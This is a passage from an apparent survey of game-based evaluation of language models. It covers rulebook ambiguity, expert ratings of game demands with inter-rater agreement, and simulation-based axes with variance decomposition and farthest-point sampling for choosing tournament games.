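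Agreement between the rebuilt game and the engine doesn't prove that the text is clear, either, because the second model may have guessed a missing rule correctly. Asking it several times helps less than one might expect. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had three models each write ten programs per task for short Python tasks with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. For 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically. When one task asked for the largest value in a list that mixed numbers and text, Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs all returned the largest number, but the task's designers wanted the largest integer.

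A model can interpret an ambiguous description differently depending on the formal language it writes in. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a task that asks whether one word, or a rotation of it, appears inside another. The task description doesn't cover empty words. When a model wrote formal specifications of the task, most of those in one language required the answer "true" for an empty word, while most of those in another required "false". Rebuilding each game in two languages, or with models from several developers, might therefore expose ambiguities that a single rebuild misses.

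### Why sharing a rulebook is not enough

Shadarevian and colleagues point out that the defects are symmetric. Both players receive the same text, and each model plays both seats of every deal, so a bad sentence can't favour Alice or Bob in the final ratings, though it can still favour one model over another.

Suppose model X is better than model Y by k chips per deal, and moving first is worth s chips. Suppose also that X misreads a bad sentence in the rulebook and Y doesn't, which lowers X's margin over Y by r chips per deal. X's expected margin is then k + s − r when it moves first and k − s − r when it moves second, for an average of k − r. Swapping seats therefore removes the advantage of moving first but not the effect of the misreading, which would cancel only if the sentence hurt both models equally.

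There is good evidence that models read the same sentence differently. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) argues that ambiguity depends partly on the model, because two models can give different valid answers to the same question. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) asked six low-cost models whether the helper in a support conversation had met certain written criteria. The odds that two models disagreed were 5.6 times higher for criteria with a negation, a condition or an exception than for plain ones. GENSTRAT's rulebooks contain many conditions, so models may read them differently too.

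In some conversations, a client only hinted at the situation that an exception covered. With criteria in English, one model followed the literal wording in 92% of its verdicts on these conversations, and another did so in 47%. The models usually repeated their own verdicts when asked again, so chance explains only part of the disagreement. Stronger models may do better. Claude Opus 5.5, which could reason at greater length, gave conflicting verdicts on English criteria with the same meaning in at most about 2% of cases. But Claude had also written the test material, which may have helped it.

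Chance matters more in *DRIP-R* (2026), where models had to apply ambiguous shop policies to customers' cases. All four models agreed in only 4.2% of cases, but agreement between repeated runs of the same model was also low, at 34.2% for GPT-5 and 69.5% for GPT-4.1. Researchers comparing how two models read a rule therefore need to run each model repeatedly, or they will mistake random variation for a difference between the models.

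### Testing whether the wording changed play

Shadarevian and colleagues first recalculated the ratings without the games that had each kind of defect. Models that were close together sometimes changed places, but the broad groups of strong, middling and weak models stayed the same. No rating moved by more than 0.28 chips per game. That is small compared with the 3.3 chips between the best and worst models, but the top six are only 0.27 chips apart, so a change of this size could reorder them. The test also can't isolate the effect of the wording, because dropping every game with an unclear auction prize also removes the auctions themselves, and some models may be better at auctions.

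They then gave models the same situation twice in each of 12 games, changing only one sentence from its original wording to a clearer one. The clearer wording changed decisions for only one sentence, in an auction, where one model's bids changed. The hidden-cost sentence had no effect on chips, which the researchers attribute to another line in the rulebooks that makes both stacks public. The auction result shows that the objection to the symmetry argument can hold in practice, since both players in a match read the same sentence but the unclear wording affected only one model's bids. The test as a whole suggests that such cases were rare.

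To measure the effect on ratings, they reran two games affected by the engine bug and two auction games where the wording seemed most likely to matter. No model moved more than one place, and the largest change in strength was 0.13 chips per game. The small change is reassuring because these were the games where they had most reason to expect problems.

Finally, they replayed 542 matches across all 34 games with revised rulebooks, keeping the original deals but using the corrected text and engine. The models made the same decisions as before 84% to 94% of the time. When given an identical prompt twice, the same models gave the same answer 88% to 97% of the time, so most of the changed decisions would have changed even without the revisions. The remaining gap of a few percentage points could come from the new wording, the repaired engine or updates to the models since the tournament.

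No model changed group in these replays, but the result changed significantly in one of the seven pairings, GPT-5.4 against GPT-6 Astra. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold and the seven tests were independent, there was about a 30% chance that luck would produce at least one such result. But 542 matches are only about 16 per game, or 77 per pairing, which is too few to rule out small effects. The defects almost certainly didn't cause the large gaps between strong and weak models, but they may have affected the order of models that are close together.

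## Describing games by their rules and by expert ratings

A tournament shows which model won, but explaining the result requires describing what each game demanded. Researchers describe games by placing them on axes, each of which measures how much a game demands of one kind of thinking, such as planning. The two easiest methods are to read properties off the rules and to ask people who know the games, neither of which requires playing a match.

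### Labels from the rules

Six properties come up repeatedly:

| Property | Question | Contrasting games |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Can every player see the full state of the game? | Chess, poker |
| Chance | Do shuffles or dice affect play? | Checkers, poker |
| Number of players | How many sides are there, and do any players have partners? | Four in a Row, Word Association |
| Payoff structure | Does one side lose whatever the other gains? | Chess, Bargaining |
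| Communication | Can players exchange messages? | Bargaining, Coin Game |
| Horizon | How many decisions does a player make? | Bargaining (about 4), chess (about 42) |

Horizon is the hardest of these to interpret, because a long contest doesn't necessarily require long plans. A Game Arena poker episode takes about 258 decisions per side, but it consists of 100 hands, so each side makes an average of fewer than three decisions per hand.

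In GTBench, Duan and colleagues labelled ten games in this way and marked the abilities each one requires. They labelled both tic-tac-toe and Connect-4 as zero-sum games with complete information, no chance and a first-player advantage, and marked board strategy as the only ability either requires. Yet many children learn never to lose at tic-tac-toe, while researchers didn't solve Connect-4 until 1988. Labels like these can group games, but they can't rank games in the same group by difficulty.

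GameBench has the same problem. Costarelli and colleagues sorted nine games into six yes-or-no categories, and *Hive* and *Santorini* both fall only under abstract strategy. Yet the human baseline had the highest rating of all players at *Hive* and the lowest at *Santorini*. It played few matches, so luck may explain some of the gap, but the categories don't predict one.

Costarelli and colleagues call their categories orthogonal, meaning independent of one another. But the only two games they selected that involve social deduction also involve hidden information, language and cooperation. If a model does badly at both games, any of these four features could be the cause.

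Labelling games also takes judgement. GameBench doesn't list *Codenames* under hidden information, but Plomecka and colleagues classify Word Association, their version of the same game, as having imperfect information because the guesser can't see which words belong to which team.

One way to rank games with the same labels is by size. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models against conventional game programs, classifies eight games by hidden information and chance, then adds a measure of size. For games without hidden information, this measure is the number of possible positions, which is about 10⁴ for tic-tac-toe and 10⁴³ for chess.

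The other games are described by the number of information states and the average number of hidden situations that fit each one. Kuhn poker has 12 information states, and two situations fit each, since the opponent may hold either of the other two cards. In two-player Texas Hold'em, the opponent can hold any of 1,225 pairs of cards before the shared cards appear, which agrees with the figure of about 10³ in BotzoneBench.

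A game's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, has about 10¹⁰⁷ positions, far more than chess. But researchers have found a winning strategy for the version without opening restrictions, and Li and colleagues describe the game's strategic complexity as moderate. Games with hidden information can also rank differently depending on whether size is measured by the number of information states or by the number of hidden situations consistent with each state. Texas Hold'em has more information states than Mahjong (10¹⁶² against 10¹²¹), but each state in Mahjong is consistent with about 10⁴⁵ times as many hidden situations.

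Rule labels still help check that a suite covers different types of game and group results by type. They help little within GENSTRAT, because all 50 games come from one family and share nearly every label.

### Six constructs and fifteen raters

Plomecka and colleagues add expert ratings to the rule labels. They define six constructs, or kinds of demand, and rate each game on each construct from 0 to 5:

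| Construct | What it covers | A score of 0 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and planning | Future turns, replies and long-term consequences | Good moves don't depend on what happens next | The player who looks further ahead wins |
| Tactical and constraint reasoning | Threats, forced moves and limits that matter within a turn or two | Almost anything is legal and nothing resolves locally | Breaking a constraint or missing an immediate consequence decides the game |
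| Spatial and topological reasoning | Layout, paths and connections | The game has no meaningful geometry | Reading the board is the central skill |
| Uncertainty and belief reasoning | Hidden facts, chance and updating beliefs | Both players see everything | Play is mostly inference about what is hidden |
| Social and mental-state reasoning | Others' beliefs and goals, bluffing and cooperation | The opponent matters only through the position | Success depends almost entirely on coordinating with or manipulating someone |
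| Language and pragmatics | Word associations, clues and what a speaker means | Players use only notation | Players use only words |

The raters were 15 AI research scientists who either specialised in games or were enthusiasts. They were volunteers, and none was an author of the paper. They worked independently and skipped games they didn't know, which left between 3 and 15 ratings per game, with a median of 8.5. A game's score on a construct is the average of its ratings:

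| Game | Raters | Planning | Tactical | Spatial | Belief | Social | Language | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 15 | 4.93 | 4.13 | 3.87 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Checkers | 15 | 4.40 | 3.53 | 3.47 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Four in a Row | 14 | 4.50 | 3.79 | 3.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Dots and Boxes | 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
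| Lines of Action | 3 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Poker | 15 | 2.93 | 2.73 | 0.80 | 4.93 | 4.07 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Dark Hex | 4 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 1.75 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Bargaining | 7 | 2.14 | 2.00 | 0.29 | 4.14 | 4.14 | 1.14 | 0.70 |
| Word Association | 9 | 1.22 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 3.11 | 3.89 | 4.56 | 0.67 |
| Coin Game | 3 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

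### How closely the raters agreed

The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average difference between two ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement is the average difference between any two ratings in the set, regardless of item. The measure is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when ratings of the same item are no more alike than random pairs. It also works when raters skip items.

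Suppose two people rate games on belief reasoning, giving chess 0 and 1 and poker 4 and 5. One version of alpha squares the differences between ratings. The observed disagreement is then 1, the expected disagreement, averaged over all six pairs of ratings, is 11.3, and alpha is 0.91. The ordinal version uses only the order of the ratings, so 0, 1, 4 and 5 become 1, 2, 3 and 4. The expected disagreement falls to 3.3, and alpha falls to 0.70. The ordinal version suits this kind of scale because the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5.

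Over all ten games, ordinal alpha was 0.745, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.725 to 0.824. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.8, though values above 0.667 allow tentative conclusions, so the raters' agreement is decent but not high. Some of the agreement also comes from obvious contrasts between games. Every rater gave six of the games a language score of 0, and poker clearly has more hidden information than chess. Such easy cases raise alpha without showing that the raters can reliably tell whether chess or checkers requires more planning.

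The raters did not always follow the definitions. A belief score of 0 means that both players see everything. All five classic board games fit that definition, but their average scores range from 0.20 to 1.00. Some raters may have been thinking of uncertainty about the opponent's plans.

Agreement can be higher when raters share more background or the games are simpler. In *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), three of the authors rated 100 video games on seven capabilities. Their alpha was 0.81 overall and ranged from 0.56 to 0.84 for single capabilities. Authors probably understand their own definitions better than outsiders do, but they may also overlook the same things.

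*RTSGameBench* (2026) used five small strategy games, each designed to emphasise one demand. Five raters who didn't know the intended demands gave them an average of 4.52 out of 5, compared with 2.22 for the other demands. Existing games like chess were not designed to isolate one skill, so they are harder to rate.

### Rating two games

Dots and Boxes and poker show how the scale works. In Dots and Boxes, a player who draws the fourth side of a box wins the box and must move again. Here is one reasonable set of scores for the two games, with the raters' averages in brackets:

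| Construct | Dots and Boxes | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5: the winner often prepares the endgame many moves earlier (4.00) | 3: a bet affects later rounds, but a hand is short (2.93) |
| Tactical | 4: drawing a third side gives away a box (4.00) | 3: players must compare the price of a call with the pot (2.73) |
| Spatial | 4: boxes join into chains (4.00) | 0: cards have no layout (0.80) |
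| Belief | 0: everything is visible (0.25) | 5: the opponent's cards are hidden (4.93) |
| Social | 0: the position is all that matters (0.75) | 4: bluffing depends on what the opponent believes (4.07) |
| Language | 0: players only name lines (0.00) | 0: players only name bets (0.80) |

A weak player might rate Dots and Boxes very differently. Suppose two chains of five boxes remain, and Bob has to draw a line that opens one of them. If Alice takes all five boxes, she must move again and open the other chain, so Bob takes the other five and they split the boxes 5–5. A strong player takes only three and leaves the last two for Bob. He takes them with one line, but then has to open the second chain, and Alice wins 8–2. Someone who doesn't know this trick may think the game is about taking every available box, and give planning a 1.

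If one of the eight raters had given planning a 1 instead of a 4, the average would have dropped from 4.00 to about 3.6. The same change by one of the three people who rated Lines of Action would have lowered its planning score by a full point. The raters also reported being less familiar with the rarer games, averaging 4.33 out of 5 for chess but 2.67 for Lines of Action and the Coin Game. Plomecka and colleagues did not ask about playing strength, which can be low even in people who know a game well.

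The scale rates what decides a game's outcome, which depends on who is playing. Beginners at chess often lose because they overlook an immediate threat, so tactics decide most of their games. Strong players rarely make such mistakes, so planning matters more when they play each other. Weak players may therefore be right about their own games.

### What the ratings may miss about models

Language models differ from people more than strong players differ from weak ones. Raters gave Word Association a social score of 3.89 because a person giving a clue has to imagine how a partner will understand it. In Game Arena, however, the partner is another copy of the same model, which probably associates words similarly. Two friends who played three matches of *Codenames* for GameBench lost two of them. Costarelli and colleagues suggested that two copies of a model can predict each other more easily.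 The game may therefore require less social reasoning from a model than the raters thought.

The way a program presents a game also changes which skills the game requires. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested models on *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares. When the models received the positions of boxes and walls as text instead of as a picture, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 1.0 to 6.0 and o4-mini's from 1.3 to 5.3. These models are now old, but the comparison shows that part of the difficulty came from reading the picture. A human rater used to seeing a board could easily overlook this.

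Chess and Lines of Action have similar scores on the six constructs, but models rank differently at the two games. Gemini 3.8 Flash came 2nd of 39 models at chess and 17th at Lines of Action, while Claude Opus 5 came 26th at chess and 6th at Lines of Action. This suggests that the constructs don't cover everything that matters. One possible reason for the difference is that models have seen far more writing about chess than about Lines of Action, which none of the constructs measures.

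Gemini 4 Carbon is a more extreme case. It came first at the other four classic board games but last at Dots and Boxes, which the ratings wouldn't have predicted. The cause may be technical, since it wrote about 46,000 tokens per turn there, more than in any other game, and may have run into a limit.

The constructs also overlap. Across the ten games, the correlation is 0.92 between planning and tactical scores, 0.92 between belief and social scores, and −0.88 between planning and social scores. Most of the games therefore fall into two groups, board games and games about hidden information or other people. A model that does well at the board games will look good at both planning and tactics, even if it is good at only one of them.

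Dark Hex could help separate the constructs because it scores high on planning and belief but low on social reasoning, though the raters agreed least about this game. Language depends almost entirely on Word Association, since no other game scores above 1.14 on it. More games would help, but Ying and colleagues found that even 100 were too few to regress performance reliably on all seven of their capabilities, partly because few games emphasised some of them.

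Scores on different constructs aren't directly comparable. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) bases its levels loosely on how many people could meet each demand, but still warns that a 4 for working memory isn't equivalent to a 4 for understanding other minds. Game Arena's scale describes only 0 and 5, so its scores give even less reason to conclude that chess requires more planning than poker requires bluffing.

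### Comparing games with other tests

Researchers can avoid relying on human judgement by checking which other tests rank models in the same order as a game does. *lmgame-Bench* compared eight models' results on video games with their results on 20 established benchmarks. *Sokoban* scores rose with scores in mathematics and coding, while scores on *Ace Attorney*, a text-heavy courtroom game, rose with those on a language test.

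The researchers then predicted each game's ranking from five categories: language, physics, visual understanding, mathematics and coding. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.93 for *Sokoban* and between 0.82 and 0.87 for *Tetris*, *Ace Attorney* and *Candy Crush*. The method failed for *2048* (0.25) and *Super Mario Bros* (0.30).

The high figures are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers fitted the formula's five weights and a constant to only eight models. An ordinary regression of that size would typically reach a correlation of about 0.85 even if random numbers replaced the five categories. This comparison is rough because all the published weights are zero or positive, and requiring that would make a good fit by chance less likely. Testing the formula on models that weren't used to fit it would be more convincing.

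General ability is another confound. A good model tends to do well at everything, so scores on a game that mainly tests planning will also correlate with scores on a memory test. Ying and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.90 between their capability scores and outside tests of similar abilities, but their overall ranking also had a correlation of 0.94 with a general index of model ability. To show that a game measures planning in particular, researchers would need its scores to correlate more strongly with planning tests than with other tests, which is difficult to establish with seven or eight models.

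Correlations also can't describe a game until several models have played it many times. Expert ratings are available sooner, but they require people who know the game, and nobody knows a game that a program has just generated. GENSTRAT selects from a pool of 2,000 such games, so it measures each game's demands by simulating play.

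## Measuring a game's demands by simulated play

In simulated play, a computer plays a game thousands of times and measures what happens. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) uses this to model how fun people think a new game would be. One of its measures, the reward for thinking, is the share of games that a simple simulated player wins against an opponent that moves at random. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (2021) suggests comparing win rates across programs of different strengths to estimate how much strategy a game contains.

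Win rates show how much skill matters in a game, but not which skill, so Shadarevian and colleagues look at single decisions. Their program lets simple artificial players play a game, stops at a decision, tries every legal action and compares the payoffs. It uses no language model. The axes are supposed to explain why language models do better in some games than in others, and that explanation would be circular if the axis scores came from the models' own results.

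### The five axes

| Axis | What a high score means | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| State space | Players can face many different situations | log₁₀ N |
| Temporal contingency | The value of an action depends on how the deal unfolds | I / (A + C + I) |
| Opponent dependence | The best action depends on who the opponent is | (mean over opponents of the best V − best mean V) / σ |
| Information | The best action depends on the player's own cards | (mean over hands of the best V − best mean V) / σ |
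| Precision | Choosing the wrong action is expensive | (best V − mean V of the other actions) / σ |

N is the number of distinct information states that occur in 3,000 deals of random play. A, C and I are the parts of the variance in payoffs due to the action, the circumstances, and the combination of the two, respectively. V is the average payoff of an action, and σ is the standard deviation of the final payoff when both players move at random. Dividing by σ makes games with different stakes comparable. For opponent dependence, information and precision, the table gives the standard decision-theory formulas, which may differ in detail from GENSTRAT's own estimators.

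State space is the simplest axis. Kuhn poker has 12 information states, so it would score log₁₀ 12, or about 1.1. Each extra point means ten times as many states. Games with larger state spaces also tend to have longer rulebooks (rank correlation 0.82), so a high score can reflect more reading as well as more situations to think about.

The count of distinct information states is too low for big games. GENSTRAT accepts only games in which random players make at most ten moves each on average, so 3,000 deals can contain at most about 60,000 decisions, and the count can't exceed that. When Shadarevian and colleagues sampled one of the hardest games more heavily, they found millions of distinct states. The axis therefore separates small games from large ones but understates the differences among the largest.

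### Replaying a decision

The other axes need an estimate of what each action is worth. A single playout is not enough, because the result also depends on the hidden cards, the opponent and the moves that follow. The program therefore replays each sampled decision in many different circumstances, or contexts. It combines:

- 4 continuations, meaning ways the player might play the rest of the deal
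- 9 opponents, each following a different policy
- 10 worlds, each fixing the cards the player can't see and the luck still to come

That makes 360 contexts, and the program plays every legal action once in each. A decision with three legal actions takes 1,080 replays.

The policies come from a population of simple players whose moves are close to random. They don't search ahead or need training, so the program can create them for any game it generates. It can also draw a new set of players and repeat the measurement to check whether the scores depend on which players were drawn.

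All the actions face the same 360 contexts, a technique known as common random numbers. Suppose the program instead tested a call on one shuffle and a fold on another. The call might look better only because it met weaker cards. The variance of a difference between two payoffs X and Y is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

If two actions' payoffs each have a variance of 4 and separate shuffles make them independent, the difference between them has a variance of 8. If using the same shuffle gives the payoffs a correlation of 0.8, their covariance is 3.2 and the variance of the difference drops to 1.6. The program then needs only a fifth as many replays for the same accuracy. The benefit is smaller when the two actions lead to different phases of the game, because later draws no longer happen at matching points in the two replays.

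### Splitting the variance

Temporal contingency comes from the full table of payoffs, with a row for each action and a column for each context. Here is a tiny version with two actions and two equally likely futures:

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | +3 | −1 | 1 |
| Action B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The action variance measures how far the row averages lie from the overall average of 0.5. The row averages are 1 and 0, each half a chip away, so the action variance is 0.5² = 0.25. The context variance does the same for the column averages, which are 1.5 and −0.5. Each is one chip away, so the context variance is 1² = 1.

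What remains is the interaction. If actions and futures simply added up, action A in future 1 would pay the overall average, plus half a chip for the action, plus one chip for the future, or 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. It actually pays 3, so one chip is left over. The other three cells also miss their predictions by one chip, some upwards and some downwards, and the interaction variance is 1. In general, for an action a and a context c, the leftover is

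payoff(a, c) − average(a) − average(c) + overall average

and the interaction variance is the average of its square. The three parts add up to the total variance of the four payoffs, 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25. The temporal share is the interaction divided by the total, 1 / 2.25, or about 0.44.

The idea is reasonable. A large action part means one action is better on average, so a player can learn it and stop thinking. A large context part means luck or circumstances move all payoffs together, which the player can't control. A large interaction means an action's value depends on what else happens in the game, so the player has to think about what that will be.

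A large interaction doesn't always make a decision difficult, though. If the payoff of action A in future 2 were +1 instead of −1, A would be better than B in both futures, and a player would need no foresight to choose it. But A's advantage would be three chips in one future and one chip in the other, so the interaction variance would be 0.25 out of a total of 1.5, a temporal share of 0.17.

### What "temporal" measures

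The name suggests planning, but the formula counts any context that changes the relative value of the actions, whether it lies in the future or not. Imagine a game with a single move. Someone has tossed a coin and covered it, and the player bets on heads or tails:

| | The coin shows heads | The coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | +1 | −1 |
| Bet on tails | −1 | +1 |

Both bets average zero, and so do both columns, so all the variance is interaction and the temporal share is 1, the highest possible score. But the game ends after one move and requires no planning. The axis therefore reflects hidden information as well as planning.

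The same thing happens in Kuhn poker, where Alice's payoffs when she holds the Queen and faces a bet are those of actions A and B in the worked example. Compared with folding, calling gains her three chips if Bob has the Jack and loses her one if he has the King. If both cards are equally likely, her decision has a temporal share of 0.44, even though it is the last move of the deal and the two "futures" are cards that Bob may already be holding.

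Seed 4643, the eight-card game described earlier, ranks in the 88th percentile of the 50 games on this axis. It rewards planning, since the size of the first bet decides whether any cards remain for later, but it also includes the secret choice between Press, Hold and Bluff. If winning an extra card counts as +1, losing it to the opponent as −1 and no draw as 0, and Bob chooses each option equally often, the interaction accounts for 78% of the variance. Guessing Bob's choice requires little planning, so this phase probably raises the game's temporal score without adding much to its planning demands.

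The program combines every continuation with every opponent and every world, so its replays could support a narrower measure of how much an action's value changes with the continuation alone. That change would be zero for the bet on the coin and large in a game where a player must save chips for a later auction. The measure would miss the effect of opponents' later moves, which also matter for planning, but it would exclude the effect of cards that are already on the table.

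There is some evidence that the temporal axis reflects planning as well as hidden cards. Shadarevian and colleagues had a language model grade the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves, including how far it looked ahead, on a scale from 0 to 3. An extra point for planning was associated with a result 0.93 chips better in games high on the temporal axis than in other games (standard error 0.34). Reasoning about one's own hand showed a similar pattern in games high on the information axis. These are associations, and a move with a lot at stake later may prompt both longer plans and larger margins.

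The researchers also chose these axes after seeing most of the results. The May 2026 version of their paper profiled the models on six other axes, and neither pattern is statistically significant on those. The program calculates the new axes without using any model's results, but the researchers chose the definitions and could see which ones produced significant patterns.

### Opponents, hands and mistakes

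Kuhn poker also illustrates the other three axes. When both players flip a coin for every decision, the standard deviation of the payoff (σ in the formulas) is about 1.45 chips.

To illustrate opponent dependence, suppose Alice holds the Queen and Bob has bet. Bob is either timid and bets only with the King, or wild and also bets with the Jack. Calling averages −2 chips against the timid Bob and 0 against the wild one, while folding always loses 1 chip. If both types are equally likely at this point and Alice can't tell them apart, calling and folding both average −1. If she knew which Bob she was facing, she would fold against the timid one and call the wild one, for an average of −0.5. Knowing her opponent's type therefore gains her half a chip on average, or 0.34 standard deviations.

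On the information axis, the same reasoning applies to the player's own cards. Suppose a player faces a bet from someone who always bets. With the Jack, the best move is to fold and lose 1 chip. With the Queen, calling breaks even on average, and with the King it wins 2 chips. A player who looks at the card therefore wins a third of a chip on average. A player who can't look does best by always calling, which breaks even, so seeing the private card is worth a third of a chip at this decision.

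Precision measures how much a mistake lowers a player's payoff. For example, calling a bet with the Jack loses 1 chip more than folding, a difference of 0.69 standard deviations. Precision doesn't measure how easy a mistake is to make. When Alice holds the Queen against a Bob who bluffs exactly a third of the time, calling and folding are worth the same, so the precision is zero, even though this is one of the harder decisions in the game to analyse.

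Opponent dependence and precision are both measured per decision, and Shadarevian and colleagues point out that they tend to be smaller in long games, where each decision carries less of the total stakes. If knowing the opponent is worth 0.05 standard deviations at each of ten decisions, it may matter as much over the whole deal as it would in a game where it is worth 0.5 at a single decision. The longer game would still score only a tenth as high on opponent dependence.

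### How little the opponent matters

Shadarevian and colleagues also calculated opponent dependence over a whole deal, by comparing whole strategies instead of single actions. The median was 0.06% of the variance in outcomes.

That percentage makes the effect look smaller than it is, because the cards cause most of the variation in a single deal and variance gives large effects disproportionate weight. The square root of 0.0006 is about 0.024, so the effect is typically about 2.4% of a standard deviation of the payoff. In a game with a standard deviation of five chips, that would be about an eighth of a chip per deal, which is still small. A game may rank high on this axis only because adapting to the opponent matters so little in the other games.

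The small value may come partly from the simulated players. Suppose every simulated Bob ignored his cards and bet after a pass with some fixed probability. Whatever that probability was, a Bob who bet would be as likely to hold the Jack as the King. Alice, holding the Queen, would therefore always do better to call, and opponent dependence would be zero at this decision. But if Bob does look at his cards, Alice should respond to a timid Bob and a wild Bob in opposite ways. A field of language models could include more such contrasts than a population of near-random players, which may have few.

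This limits what a result on the axis can show. If a model does no better in games with high opponent dependence, it may be bad at reading opponents, or there may have been little to gain from reading them. In a tournament where each match is one deal against an unknown player, both explanations are plausible.

### Simple players and strong players

Other measures based on simulated play have the same difficulty. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) discusses measuring a game's depth by the length of the longest chain of players in which each one beats the next at least 60% of the time. Deeper games should have longer chains, because there is more to learn between beginner and expert. But the length depends on which players one allows. The paper constructs an enormous chain for Go from players who all play very badly and resign according to numbers they have written down.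 It concludes that depth makes no sense without some restriction on the set of players.

GENSTRAT's axes also depend on the choice of players, but less extremely. A near-random player often reaches positions that a strong player would avoid, and may rarely reach the ones that strong players aim for. In seed 4643, each player has seven chips left after paying into the pot. A player who picks a bet at random from one to seven chips bets four or more 57% of the time. If the opponent calls, the betting ends early and two cards stay in the deck for the guessing game. Good players may prefer smaller bets, in which case the simulation gives this branch too much weight. Simulated continuations have a similar effect, since an early move that prepares a clever later one will look useless if nobody plays the later move.

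A researcher could check the axes by replacing the random policies with stronger, equilibrium ones and seeing whether the games keep their order. Equilibrium policies are known for 27 of the 50 games, but not for the largest ones, where random play is most likely to miss important positions. Replaying decisions from the models' own matches would cover those games, but the axes would then depend on the performance they are meant to explain.

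### Noise and overlap

The scores are estimates from samples, so they contain noise. Shadarevian and colleagues report three checks for the temporal, opponent and precision axes, and for all five a measure of overlap called the variance inflation factor:

| Axis | Sampling error | Agreement between seats | Agreement with a rerun | Variance inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State space | – | – | – | 1.70 |
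| Temporal contingency | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.48 |
| Opponent dependence | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| Precision | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 1.66 |
| Information | – | – | – | 1.30 |

The sampling error is the typical error in one game's score, divided by the standard deviation of scores across games. If two games are one standard deviation apart on precision, the error in the difference between them is √2 × 0.31, or 0.44 standard deviations, so the gap is a little over twice its error. On temporal contingency, the same gap would be more than three times its error. The axes can separate games whose scores differ clearly, but can't reliably order games with similar scores.

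Seat agreement is the rank correlation between the scores for Alice's decisions and those for Bob's. It is low for precision, at 0.44, but a game can make different demands on its two players. In Kuhn poker, Bob makes exactly one decision per deal, while Alice may make two. Averaging over the seats hides such differences, though this matters little in a tournament where every model plays both seats.

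For the rerun, the researchers drew a new population of policies and used about two-thirds as many replays. The new scores had rank correlations of between 0.86 and 0.92 with the original ones, so the scores depend little on which particular players were drawn. But the new players came from the same kind of population as the old ones, so the rerun can't reveal an error that all near-random players share.

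The axes are also correlated. Across the 50 games, state space has a rank correlation of −0.50 with opponent dependence, −0.45 with precision and +0.44 with temporal contingency. Opponent dependence and precision have a correlation of 0.48. Games with larger state spaces therefore tend to score higher on temporal contingency and lower on opponent dependence and precision, the two axes measured in chips per decision. If a model does well in games with large state spaces, part of its success may look like skill at handling temporal contingency.

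A regression can separate the axes statistically, but the more they overlap, the less precise the result. The variance inflation factor measures this cost. To calculate it for one axis, a researcher predicts that axis from the other four and finds R², the share of its variance that they explain:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

An axis unrelated to the others has a variance inflation factor of 1. The highest value here is 2.00, for opponent dependence, so the other axes explain half of its variance. This overlap makes the uncertainty of a model's slope on that axis √2, or about 1.4, times what it would otherwise be. The problem is mild by the usual thresholds of 5 or 10. A low factor shows only that an axis contains something the others don't, which need not be planning, since the bet on the coin would add to the temporal score just as well.

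### Choosing the 50 games

GENSTRAT's pool contains 2,000 accepted games. Picking 50 at random would mostly give typical ones, with few examples of unusual combinations. Shadarevian and colleagues instead used farthest-point sampling, which treats each game as a point whose coordinates are its axis scores and spreads the selection out:

1. Rescale every axis so that the lowest game in the pool scores 0 and the highest scores 1.
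2. Start with the game closest to the centre of the pool.
3. For every game not yet chosen, find the distance to the nearest chosen game.
4. Add the game for which this distance is largest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 50 games.

Suppose a pool has only five games and two axes, and the task is to choose four. P is at (0.5, 0.5), Q at (0.1, 0.2), R at (0.9, 0.9), S at (0.8, 0.2) and T at (0.2, 0.3). P is the most central, so it comes first. The table shows each remaining game's distance to the nearest chosen one:

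| Game | With P chosen | With P and R chosen | With P, R and Q chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.50 | 0.50 | chosen |
| R | 0.57 | chosen | chosen |
| S | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| T | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

R is farthest from P, so it is selected second, and Q is selected third. Q is close to T, so selecting Q reduces T's distance from 0.36 to 0.14. S therefore takes the last place, and T is left out.

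The method chooses games one at a time, without accounting for later choices. Even so, the largest distance from any game in the pool to its nearest chosen game is at most twice the smallest possible with any choice of 50 games. The selection is also hard to manipulate, because the researchers don't pick games by hand and the method doesn't use any model's results.

Farthest-point sampling favours the edges of the pool, so rare and extreme games get as much weight as common ones. A model's average over the 50 games is therefore not an estimate of how it would do on a typical game from the generator. With many axes, the selection also cannot cover every combination of high and low scores. Six axes give 64 combinations, more than the number of games in the tournament.

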